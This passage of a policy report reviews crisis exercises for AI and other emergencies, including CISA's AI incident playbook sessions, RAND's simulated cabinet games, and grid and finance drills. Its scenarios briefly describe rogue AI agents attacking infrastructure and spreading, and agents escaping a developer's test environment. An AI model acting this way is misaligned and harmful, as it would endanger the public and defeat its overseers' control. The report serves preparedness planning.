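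The playbook is less clearly suited to dangerous capabilities. A developer whose unreleased model finds a flaw in a web server can report that flaw as a vulnerability, but if the model has only become much better at finding flaws, there may be no incident or particular vulnerability to report. The 2024 disclosure proposal called for a separate route for reporting capabilities because of this distinction.

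CISA says the exercises helped refine the playbook, but its announcements give no examples of what changed. An example would be much better evidence that they helped than the praise from ten companies that CISA published after the first session. An exercise would have been worth running if, for instance, it had shown that half the companies phoned one office when the draft told them to email another.

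The only test of the playbook that CISA has described used the draft. CISA's page on the exercise series lists only the two sessions from 2024, but it still describes the playbook as forthcoming. The page is evidently out of date, so it can't show whether anyone has used or rehearsed the finished version. When CISA published the playbook, it promised regular updates because AI and the threats were changing quickly.

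Other organizations may also have used the scenario, since WaterISAC encouraged its members to consider using it in their own exercises. A small water utility needs only a meeting room and a free afternoon to do this. Without a developer taking part, though, its staff would have to guess what a developer would tell them and when.

#### A participant's objection

Lucas, an AI security specialist who attended the first session, wrote in *Thoughts* that CISA had done a great job and should hold more exercises, but that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve in one go. A large group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. Government agencies differ too, so a firm might happily tell the Defense Department about an attack but hesitate to tell the Justice Department, which can prosecute people.

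Lucas suggested starting with what each organisation needs to know and cannot find out. A cloud company might want to know which stolen passwords attackers are using, while a hospital might want to know which machine to unplug. Each exchange has its own risks, so a single procedure is unlikely to suit both. Lucas also suspected that channels for sharing might already exist but go unused because the risks seemed greater than the benefits. Intel's silence towards US-CERT in 2017 fits this explanation well.

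Lucas also doubted whether an AI incident is very different from an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Existing procedures in security, health care and finance might cope with AI if they were faster. The Medicare breach only partly supports this view, because the usual procedure confirmed the flaw but was slow to alert ministers.

### RAND's simulated cabinets

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest series of AI crisis simulations with published results. Its "Day After AGI" exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Many of the crises in them could happen with less advanced AI.

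Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In most of the published American sessions, they play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future and has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis and they discuss what to do. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Note-takers record which questions the players argue about and which plans and capabilities they wish they had.

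In about a year, RAND's team ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the series. At two hours per session, that averages about 13 players each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

Four of the published reports cover 23 sessions between them:

| Scenario | Sessions | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
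| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says that it has already done so and asks for government support. |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading. |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. |
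| FlowGPT | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. A rival open model then appears, with the same capabilities and few safeguards. |

### Whom to blame and what to switch off

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of the Robot Insurgency sessions, which RAND ran in spring 2025. In the first turn, nobody knows who attacked the United States. All four groups argued about who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible.

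If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Beijing from moving against Taiwan at the same time. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate with China very quickly to lock down networks. Sending warships towards Taiwan would make it hard to then ask Beijing for help with its data centres.

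The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles.

Carrying out these steps was harder. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it selectively. Players asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but did not have one, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list names broad sectors such as "energy", which is little help in deciding which substation to disconnect. Players would also have needed cooperation from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad.

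In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted a back channel with China that officials had set up before the crisis. Players in one session noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, so a contact list might be useless without a separate way to communicate.

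In two sessions, players discussed what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. The players did not reach agreement in either session.

These results support parts of the 2024 disclosure proposal, particularly working out contacts and plans for each danger in advance. They support early warning less directly, because the scenario starts after the attack. If a developer had warned the players a month earlier that its agents could spread by themselves, they could have spent that month looking for the substation.

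### When attacks become a national crisis

RAND's European sessions gave officials a scenario closer to today's problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers dealing with criminals who used the fictional FlowGPT for cyberattacks.

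In all three countries, the officials argued about whether the attacks were a national crisis or an operational problem that the usual agencies could handle, and they did not respond while they argued. Suppose there are 10 attacks on hospitals in the first week, then 20, 40 and 80. The fourth week is clearly worse than the first, but no week is different enough from the one before for everyone to agree that the attacks have become a national crisis.

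Players in RAND's simulation could not agree on the size of the AI crisis, even though it was obvious that there was one. Australian officials had a similar difficulty with the Medicare breach, and they had much less information.

The officials wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. A government might decide that ministers meet if AI-enabled attacks shut down two hospitals on the same day. Deciding whether to meet would then only require counting the hospitals shut down. Such a rule would miss an attack that took down six banks and no hospitals, so a duty officer should also be able to call the meeting when the threshold hasn't been met. There will be some false alarms, but an unnecessary meeting does much less harm than a week's delay.

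In the story, the state had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so restricting the model meant admitting a failure and damaging a company that the government considered a national asset. An official who has spent two years promoting a company may find it harder to tell that company to stop, even if the relationship makes the company easier to reach. Proposals for regular contact tend not to address this drawback of close relationships.

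In the second turn, the government lost most of its leverage because criminals could now download an equally capable open model. Players could no longer protect hospitals by persuading one company to tighten its safeguards. The American framework of August 2026 has the same gap, because it exempts open models.

### Taking the developer's word for it

Officials in several scenarios had trouble checking what an AI company told them. The European players had no reliable way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of its risks. They wanted governments to have their own technical staff and to receive regular information from developers. They also saw public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. A company could still decline to share, but it might lose a contract, which would make cooperation somewhat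 less voluntary.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, a company voluntarily tells officials that it has AGI and asks for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players needed to judge whether the claim was true before they could decide on the request. They also disagreed about how much time they had. Players who thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act faster, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

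Of these four scenarios, Two Moonshots comes closest to an early warning from a developer, though the company in it wants help and so has a strong reason to exaggerate. Real warnings can have the same problem in a milder form, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview did, but officials who can run a test don't have to guess at the developer's motive.

The Robot Insurgency players reached a similar conclusion about technical expertise. They wanted people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model, and noticed that most of those people work for AI companies. Some suggested that the government build its own team, while others preferred to arrange to borrow the companies' experts at short notice. Testing by CAISI and AISI already gives the American and British governments some of this expertise, so their officials might start from a better position than the players did, as long as the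 test results had reached decision-makers.

The European players also discussed what to tell everyone else, and found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. This is encouraging for developers that would rather send most recipients only instructions because they worry about leaks. The players did not decide how widely countries should share intelligence. A small circle of allies is easier to trust, but attacks using the same model may hit countries outside that circle.

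#### Early warning in a pandemic

The disputes were different when the danger was biological. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether AI had made existing biological threats somewhat worse or had changed them completely, whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups trying to misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

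Better biological surveillance and early warning came first among the capabilities they wanted. Early warning here mostly means spotting an outbreak quickly, for example by noticing an unusual cluster of pneumonia, rather than getting a call from a developer before a model's launch. Once a virus is spreading, such a call would come far too late. A call before launch could still help with surveillance, because a public health body that knew what kind of virus a new model could help design would have a better idea of what to look for.

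### Companies at the table

AI developers were largely missing from the sessions RAND has described in most detail. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Girven says industry leaders have taken part in the wider series. But when the Robot Insurgency players recommended a partnership with AI companies, no group of company representatives was there to say what the companies would agree to.

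The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 brought together executives from 14 technology companies and officers from US Cyber Command. In the scenario, a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyberwar, and an enemy's AI keeps adapting its attacks faster than people can respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, each executive suggested how to handle the situation and then answered questions from officers and officials.

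The exercise was more like a seminar than a rehearsal, and it did not produce definitive answers. But the Army planned to buy some of the tools that the companies suggested and have two cyber defence units test them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 lessons, none of them a product to buy. The main one was that the Army needed to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval, because it might have to let them do more in a war.

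The exercise is decent evidence that officials and companies can learn from each other in a day. It is weaker evidence that companies would warn officials about problems with their own models, because they were advising the Army on an enemy's attack and did not have to disclose any such problems. The executives were also talking to a potential customer, which would have encouraged them to be helpful.

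In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* records that people from government, universities and business took part. A full day gives a mixed group much more time than a two-hour exercise, but it makes it harder to get a minister or chief executive to attend.

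Coordination can be hard even among government bodies. FDD (2026), a policy institute in Washington, describes a NATO exercise on hybrid warfare, which combines cyberattacks with methods such as sabotage and disinformation. Some participants were in Poland and others joined from their home countries, and the teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. One observer said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". A developer that called one of those ministries could not safely assume that the others would hear about it.

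### What the companies rehearse alone

In October 2026, Curi reported that AI companies' private scenario planning included a hypothetical cyberattack that could cut off water, banking and power. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

The executives have considered an accident, in which a large group of AI agents escapes from a company's internal test environment, and a crime, in which somebody finds an unexpected way to misuse a model that is already available. These would need quite different response plans. After an escape, the developer might be the only one that knows what happened, so its first call would matter a great deal. After a crime, the bank or utility might notice first and need to find out which developer to call.

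The planning centred on Congress because executives wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster, though they saw no chance of new regulation passing at the time. They assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down, and that a Congress that understood little about the technology would struggle.

Some of this could help defenders. Legislators might choose better emergency measures if they already understood the difference between a closed model and an open one. But if executives expect an attack on water supplies within a year, it would seem sensible for them to meet briefly with a few water utilities.

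The companies may well have held such exercises. Curi's account concerns planning by senior executives, and security teams could be running practical exercises that nobody mentioned. The companies could reassure outsiders by publishing only a list of the organisations that took part and the number of problems they fixed afterwards, without any details that could help an attacker.

### How much an invented crisis can establish

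A simulation's story often determines its findings. The Robot Insurgency scenario does not reveal who the attacker is, so players are almost certain to want to know. A pandemic scenario will lead people to ask for better disease surveillance. Results are more informative when the planners did not more or less write them into the story, as when two groups could not agree on what to ask of civilians.

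Repeating an exercise makes its findings somewhat more reliable. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel with China. If only half of all such groups would ask for one, four out of four would still ask by chance about 6% of the time. This makes it fairly likely that most groups would ask for one, provided that the four resembled other groups. But RAND invited people largely because they knew about AI or national security, often on the recommendation of other experts, and people who move in the same circles may share ideas and blind spots. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between sessions, so the sessions were not exact repeats.

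The organisers also choose what to publish. RAND's analysts used notes to decide which issues had been most important, and an analyst who already favoured a back channel might notice every mention of it. RAND publishes reports that outsiders can criticise, but outsiders can read only the first scenario and the finished playbook from CISA's exercises, not an account of what went wrong in between.

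A tabletop exercise is better at revealing what people don't know than at predicting what they will do. If senior officials cannot say who is able to disconnect a power station, that gap is probably real, even though the scenario is invented. But a player who says "I would call CISA immediately" doesn't face the legal advice or commercial pressure that might stop a real company from calling. Someone playing Intel in 2017 would very likely have told US-CERT about the processor flaws within the hour, which Intel itself did not do.

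Planners could make that choice more realistic by giving the player who represents the developer a reason to hesitate. The player might learn that a warning will delay the launch by a month and that a rival is about to release a similar model. Planners could also give half the groups a named contact at the agency and the other half only a public email address, then compare how many in each half sent a warning and how soon. RAND has discussed a first step in this direction, running the Robot Insurgency scenario again with players who can identify the attacker quickly or who have a prepared plan to criticise.

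## What exercises in cybersecurity, electricity and finance revealed

AI crisis simulations are too new and too varied for their results to be compared from year to year. Organisers in cybersecurity, electricity and finance have repeated the same exercises for years. The US government began its Cyber Storm series in 2006. GridEx, for the North American power grid, and Quantum Dawn, for American finance, both began in 2011, and the Bank of England runs a British series called SIMEX. Most of the organisers publish after-action reports, which show what went wrong and sometimes whether it went wrong again in the next exercise.

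### Cyber Storm

CISA runs the Cyber Storm exercise every two years. *Cyber Storm IX* (CISA, 2024) describes the April 2024 edition, in which more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part over three days. They came from more than 100 companies, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states and 11 other countries. It was a functional exercise, so participants played from their own workplaces while controllers ran the scenario from CISA's headquarters.

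In the scenario, an invented group called the NS9 Snakes broke into companies through badly configured cloud services. The main victims were in food and agriculture. According to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026), the attacks slowed deliveries from factories to shops and stopped payments at grocers.

Many players had trouble finding the right person to contact at another organisation, so some never coordinated with anyone outside their own. Some did not know whom to contact even within their own organisation. Others discovered that their main means of communication did not work during the incident and that they had no documented backup.

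Federal officials also spent too long deciding how widely they could share a warning. Even participants from the intelligence agencies agreed, because much of the "sensitive" information had come from public sources or companies. Utility and state government staff with security clearances complained that federal agencies still did not trust them with classified information. ISACs complained that when they passed a member's warning to the government, it sometimes asked them not to tell their other members. Those ISACs would have protected their members better by telling them before telling the government.

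Few players understood who does what in the federal government during a major attack. CISA and its partner agencies rated the incident "high" on the national scoring scale, but a group convened by the National Security Council thought an incident of that size should count as "severe". Some agencies that should have helped with the rating lacked the staff to take part. CISA also found that most of the agencies responsible for particular sectors lack the knowledge and resources to coordinate a technical response. The 2024 disclosure proposal relies on agencies like these to lead groups of defenders, so it would need to give them staff as well as that role.

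Players who reported an incident to the government heard nothing back. They told CISA that a personal acknowledgement would encourage them to report sooner and in more detail next time. This is one of the easiest recommendations in the reports to carry out.

CISA deserves some credit for publishing criticism of its own work, and that criticism is probably more reliable than praise would be. But the agency mostly writes that "some" or "many" organisations had a problem, which could mean 10 of them or 150. It also could not always explain what it saw. For example, cloud companies had staff ready to help but got far fewer calls than they expected. The victims may not have known whom to call, may have coped without help, or may not have discovered the attack before the exercise ended.

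### GridEx

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards, hosts the GridEx exercise every two years through its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). APPA (2025), the association of public power utilities, reports that more than 370 organisations tested their emergency plans in GridEx VIII on November 18 and 19, 2025. Executives held a tabletop exercise the next day. The scenario involved a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

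The drones exposed a legal problem. A utility can often detect a drone over a substation, but aviation rules treat the drone as an aircraft, so the utility is not allowed to stop it in flight and has to wait until it lands. Federal agencies' advice about drones is also fragmented, according to Energy Central's *Utilities lack tools to guard power grid from drone attacks*. Better rehearsal will not help a utility that has no authority to act, so an exercise can at most show the people who write the rules what happens under them.

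NERC also recommended better communication between the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (a group of power company chief executives) and the reliability coordinators (the regional control centres that oversee the grid). It wanted military bases and their electricity suppliers to work out together how much power the most important defence sites need. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reprints both recommendations.

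GridEx has become easier for smaller organisations to join. About 250 organisations took part in 2023, and the number rose by nearly half in 2025. Participation by small and medium-sized organisations grew by 70%, according to SecurityWeek (2025), partly because the organisers offered new ways to take part. These include GridEx-in-a-Box, a ready-made exercise that a utility can run by itself.

### Quantum Dawn and SIMEX

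SIFMA, the trade association for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, runs the Quantum Dawn cybersecurity exercise every two years. SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises* explains that the Department of Homeland Security asked the association to take over the series because the department wanted industry to own it.

About 1,000 people from over 100 financial institutions, along with public agencies and other bodies, took part in the Quantum Dawn VIII exercise on November 4 to 6, 2025. SIFMA (2026) describes a deliberately severe scenario set over one week. A category 5 hurricane floods data centres in New Jersey, someone cuts a communications cable under the Atlantic, and ransomware hits ACME Clearing, a fictional clearinghouse that settles trades between banks around the world. A foreign government claims responsibility on social media for both the cable and the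 ransomware.

Nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their firm could cope with several crises at once, but only 35% said their essential staff had the credentials to get through police lines to their buildings in an emergency. The programme that issues many of these credentials is also closing. A bank that plans for everyone to work from home will not notice that its staff lack credentials until a hurricane cuts off the power at home too.

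Participants found the cable and clearinghouse scenarios harder to handle than the storm, because many firms have not mapped which outside companies they depend on, or which companies those companies depend on. SIFMA also wants firms to practise reconnecting. When ransomware hits a clearinghouse, banks can cut their links to it within minutes, but each then has to decide what evidence would show that reconnecting is safe. If 100 banks ask for different evidence, the clearinghouse must answer 100 sets of questions while trying to recover. SIFMA and the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation, the main American clearing company, have written common protocols for reconnecting, and SIFMA is now trying to get more firms to adopt them.

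British authorities have rehearsed an even larger version of the problem. In October 2024, the Bank of England announced SIMEX 24, an exercise simulating an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole financial sector had to shut down and restart (Bank of England, *SIMEX 24*, 2024). The Bank ran it with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the trade body UK Finance. *Cross Market Drill Highlights Operational Resilience Priorities* (Dowdall and Clark, 2024) mentions similar exercises in 2018 and 2022.

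As well as using simulations, British regulators require some banks to undergo realistic attacks on their actual systems, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, and in 2025 these attacks again found gaps in basic defences. These results are better evidence than a survey of participants' confidence because they show whether a hired attacker can get in.

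### Which problems came back

Losing communications when the network fails is a problem in all three American exercise series. After GridEx VII in 2023, executives looked at ways to keep voice and data links working in a crisis (Daily Energy Insider). Players in Cyber Storm IX lost their main channel and had no backup, and the cut cable was the hardest part of Quantum Dawn VIII. Participants in CISA's exercise recommended listing four channels in order of preference, such as email, telephone, a messaging service on a separate network and a satellite phone. The backups also need periodic checks, for example to make sure the satellite phone is charged.

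Contact information also remains poor. Fourteen years after the first Quantum Dawn, SIFMA still lists a global directory or emergency notification system among its next steps. HSToday notes that many Cyber Storm participants first meet their future crisis partners at the exercise. But if 15% of staff change jobs each year, about 28% of the contacts from one exercise will be out of date by the next, two years later. A directory therefore needs an owner who updates it between exercises.

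The grid reports contain a version of the same advice about coordination every time:

| Exercise | Whom the organisers wanted to coordinate better |
|---|---|
| GridEx V, 2019 | Utilities and all levels of government |
| GridEx VI, 2021 | Electricity companies and natural gas suppliers |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | Industry and the federal governments |
| GridEx VIII, 2025 | Reliability coordinators and the coordinating council; utilities and military bases |

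The exercises probably kept exposing problems over six years because each new scenario strained a different relationship, not because nobody learned anything. For example, natural gas fuels many power stations, so NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event* recommended closer contact between the gas and electricity industries, both routinely and in emergencies. That recommendation is not among the main ones reported from 2025, possibly only because the 2025 scenario put less strain on the gas supply.

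The 2023 edition of Quantum Dawn simulated the failure of an important outside supplier, and many firms already had procedures for that, according to Protiviti's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VII After-Action Report*. In the latest edition, held in 2025, dependence on outside companies was still one of the main weaknesses. The two results are consistent, because a bank may have a good plan for losing its trading platform without knowing that the platform and its backup both rent space from the same cloud company.

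Some apparent findings deserve less weight. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise*, about the 2019 edition, called "a robust partnership between the industry and government" a clear takeaway. SIFMA used the same sentence in a 2025 statement, which also announced that analysis of participants' feedback was about to begin. SIFMA may well be right about partnership, but it evidently believed this before it had looked at the results.

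#### Slow alerts, repeated reports and public confusion

Most of the evidence that warnings are too slow or too secret comes from Cyber Storm, but a federal audit found the same problem outside exercises. The Government Accountability Office asked 21 organisations about sharing threat information in 2023, and 13 cited limits on classified or sensitive material as a difficulty (CISA).

Players in Cyber Storm IX also complained about having to report one incident to several agencies. If attackers hit a state's tax office, health department and transport department together, the state might have to report to the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Transportation, as well as Homeland Security. In 2023 the White House had promised that "a call to one is a call to all". Companies were still raising the problem in the autumn of 2026. An audit office panel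 heard then that a utility can owe several agencies reports about the same incident, each with its own deadline and definitions (Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026)).

There is less evidence about conflicting public statements. In Cyber Storm, news reports of delays and errors confused the simulated public, and players were unsure when to involve their press officers and what to tell them. But CISA's findings do not describe two agencies contradicting each other in public. Such a contradiction is plausible, because agencies could not agree whether the incident was "high" or "severe".

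#### What the organisers managed to fix

NERC wanted more small utilities to take part in GridEx and got them by changing the exercise, which it controls. SIFMA could help write a reconnection protocol, but it cannot make banks use it. No trade association can declassify an alert, merge the reporting rules of several federal agencies or let a utility bring down a drone, and these problems have persisted. Banks now cope better with storms, with stronger backup power and more widely spread data centres, but SIFMA's experts credit most of this to a real disaster, Superstorm Sandy in 2012.

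### The bodies that meet between exercises

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council brings together the chief executives of private, public and cooperative utilities and the heads of their trade associations. They meet senior officials from the White House, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security several times a year. Between exercises, the council chooses joint projects, such as sharing spare equipment. In an emergency, its members and the officials hold calls to decide what the industry and the government need from each other.

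Chief executives are the right people to approve expensive measures, but the E-ISAC's analysts handle the daily security alerts. They collect reports from utilities, look for patterns and send out warnings. NERC can penalise a utility that breaks its standards, so it keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff. Otherwise, a security manager who wanted to warn other utilities about a mistake would first have to ask a lawyer whether the warning would amount to admitting a violation.

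Finance has a similar division of labour. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC, is a non-profit founded in 1999 and funded by its members, which include banks, insurers and payment companies. Their security staff share information about attacks every day and can do so without naming their own firm. A separate council of financial firms and trade associations handles policy and meets the regulators a few times a year. In Britain, regulators and companies belong to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which develops SIMEX. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the group uses such exercises to identify weaknesses and then looks for solutions the whole sector can use.

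Technical staff and executives have to pass warnings to each other, and even the well-organised electricity industry has not perfected this. After GridEx VIII, NERC still wanted better communication between the control centres that oversee the grid and the chief executives on the coordinating council. OpenAI had a similar problem in Australia, where its policy staff knew officials but its security team sent bad news to a public inbox. An AI company needs contacts in both the minister's office and the ministry's security staff.

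Participants in Cyber Storm were convinced that personal relationships matter. State officials preferred to deal with people they already knew at CISA's regional offices, and players said that knowing someone made them quicker to call and readier to trust what they heard. This is plausible, but the evidence is only what participants told CISA afterwards. CISA did not compare how quickly acquaintances and strangers shared the same information, though it could do so fairly easily in a later exercise.

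### How the grid got cyber mutual assistance

American utilities have lent each other repair crews after storms for decades. Sharing help after a cyberattack is harder, because the affected utility needs specialists who understand control systems, and every other utility may be keeping its own at home in case it is attacked next.

GridEx III, in November 2015, simulated cyber and physical attacks on many utilities at once. The executives learned from it that they had no equivalent of the storm crews for computer systems. On December 23, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In January 2016, the coordinating council set up a task force to design the Cyber Mutual Assistance programme.

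Under the programme, a utility under attack asks the other members for help, and each decides whether it can spare anyone. Members sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, so the legal work is done before an emergency starts. The programme still exists, and well over a hundred utilities have joined.

It is hard to give GridEx all the credit, because the council acted only after the attack in Ukraine. The executives had seen the gap in a simulation and then watched a real attack a month later, and either might have been enough to prompt them. The council itself probably mattered as much. It already existed, its members had the power to lend staff, and they could start work within weeks. A recommendation in an after-action report is much more useful when someone has the job of carrying it out.

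Mutual assistance also works less well when many members are attacked at once. If 100 utilities belong and each could spare two specialists, a single victim could in principle draw on 198 people. If attackers hit 50 members on the same day, the other 50 could provide only two people for each victim, and many would provide none for fear of being attacked themselves. AI makes simultaneous attacks more likely, because a flaw that a model finds in one company's control system usually exists in every system of the same make.

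### How AI development compares

| | Electricity | Finance | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the US | About 3,000 utilities | Thousands of banks and other institutions | Perhaps a dozen developers |
| Regulation | Mandatory security standards | Several regulators that can inspect banks | Some state laws; federal testing by agreement |
| Shared infrastructure | Regional grids | Clearinghouses and payment systems | Cloud services and chips |
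| Who usually knows most about a new threat | Utilities, security firms and intelligence agencies | The same, with banks in place of utilities | The developer |

The small number of developers makes some things easy, such as keeping an accurate list of each other's night-time phone numbers, which twelve companies can do without the help of a trade association. The developers also have the beginnings of a sector body in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

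Utilities at GridEx both send and receive warnings, and because they share a grid, each has reason to care if a neighbour's substation fails. AI developers would mostly send warnings, so an exercise or sector body made up only of developers would leave out nearly everyone who has to install a patch.

Utilities also have a regulatory reason to attend GridEx. Graham, the head of security and compliance at a power cooperative in North Dakota, notes that grid standards require some response plans to be tested every 15 months and others every 36 months, and that GridEx can count towards these tests. No US rule requires an AI developer to rehearse a warning to a hospital, so high attendance at GridEx is weak evidence that developers would voluntarily attend a similar exercise year after year.

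The largest difference between these exercises and one about an AI model may be how much the planners know about the threat. A plausible hurricane scenario is easy to write, and the planners of Cyber Storm based their invented malware partly on hacking tools that had leaked in 2016. A scenario about next year's AI model is much harder to write without help from the developer's own testers, who may be the only people who know what the model can almost do.

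Like CISA's AI exercises, Cyber Storm and Quantum Dawn start after the trouble has begun, so they reveal little about whether a company would share information about a danger that only it can see.

#### Lessons worth borrowing

A backup channel, a current list of contacts and a prompt reply to every report would be useful whatever the danger. The reply matters because a developer that sends a warning and hears nothing cannot tell whether officials are working on it or have not opened the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for 12 days after the company reported the flaw in the agency's portal.

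The finding about secrecy applies to the American access framework, whose benchmark is classified. If the NSA learned from a classified test that a model could attack a certain insulin pump, a hospital might be unable to receive the result. Judging by Cyber Storm, having someone on staff with a clearance might not be enough. Officials could write an unclassified warning in advance, leaving the device's name blank, and practise getting it approved in an hour.

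Developers could also copy the idea of a reconnection protocol. While the export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models offline, customers had no published criteria for judging when the models might return. If the government and the developer had agreed beforehand what evidence would be enough to restore access, a security team that relied on Mythos 5 could at least have made a sensible guess about whether to wait or switch.

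Cyber Storm also showed that many organisations buy cloud services through a reseller and have no direct contact at the cloud company. Hospitals probably buy much of their AI in the same way, inside software from a medical supplier. A developer's contact list therefore needs to include these suppliers, and a rehearsal that leaves them out will make it seem that a warning would reach hospitals sooner than it really would.

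AI developers and defenders should not copy the timetable of these exercises. NERC released its report on GridEx VIII on March 2, 2026 (APPA), 102 days after the exercise ended. That is quick for a report on 370 organisations, but Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for only 66 days before the public could use its successor. Holding an exercise every two years is slower still. Between Cyber Storm IX and the autumn of 2026, when CISA planned to hold the tenth edition, AI models went from a minor concern to finding flaws in every major operating system. Developers and defenders would do better with a two-hour exercise every few months and a one-page list of corrections the same week.

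AI developers, governments and other defenders could build partly on existing exercises. The planners of GridEx IX, due in 2027, could add a call from an AI developer a month before the simulated attack. The developer would describe what an unreleased model had just done to a copy of a common grid controller. Several hundred utilities would then have to decide how to respond to the warning, and the developer would learn how many of them it could reach.

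## Whether exercises improve the response to real emergencies

An after-action report can show that participants fixed a problem before their next exercise, but not that they would have coped with a real attack. Three government exercises offer a better test because each preceded a real emergency much like the one officials had rehearsed. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans 13 months after an exercise called Hurricane Pam. Covid-19 reached Britain 39 months after Exercise Cygnus, and the United States five months after Crimson Contagion.

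### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

After a hurricane narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998, Louisiana's emergency planners began asking for federal help to prepare for a direct hit. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina, FEMA did not fund an exercise until March 2004. That July, more than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five voluntary organisations spent eight days on it.

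Officials usually write a plan and then test it, but the organisers had too little time for that, so they had participants write the plan during the exercise. Participants planned for the aftermath of a fictional slow Category 3 hurricane that pushes water over the levees and floods the city 10 to 20 feet deep. A contractor, Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), turned the results into a 120-page draft within two weeks.

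Most of the scenario's predictions were remarkably accurate. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the transcript of a hearing on the exercise, IEM's chief executive, Madhu Beriwal, compares them with the real storm:

| | Pam | Katrina (January 2006 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People made homeless | 1.1 million | About 1 million |
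| Chemical plants flooded and shut | 57 | More than 50 |
| People without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Deaths | 61,290 | 1,100 known in Louisiana, with 3,000 to 4,000 people missing |

Pam's planners greatly overestimated the deaths, partly because they expected only 36% of people in the area to leave before the storm. Early estimates of the actual figure were 80% to 90%. Katrina also passed east of the city instead of hitting it directly. Beriwal thinks Pam's alarming death forecast encouraged officials to press for evacuation, but gives most of the credit to weather forecasters and the media.

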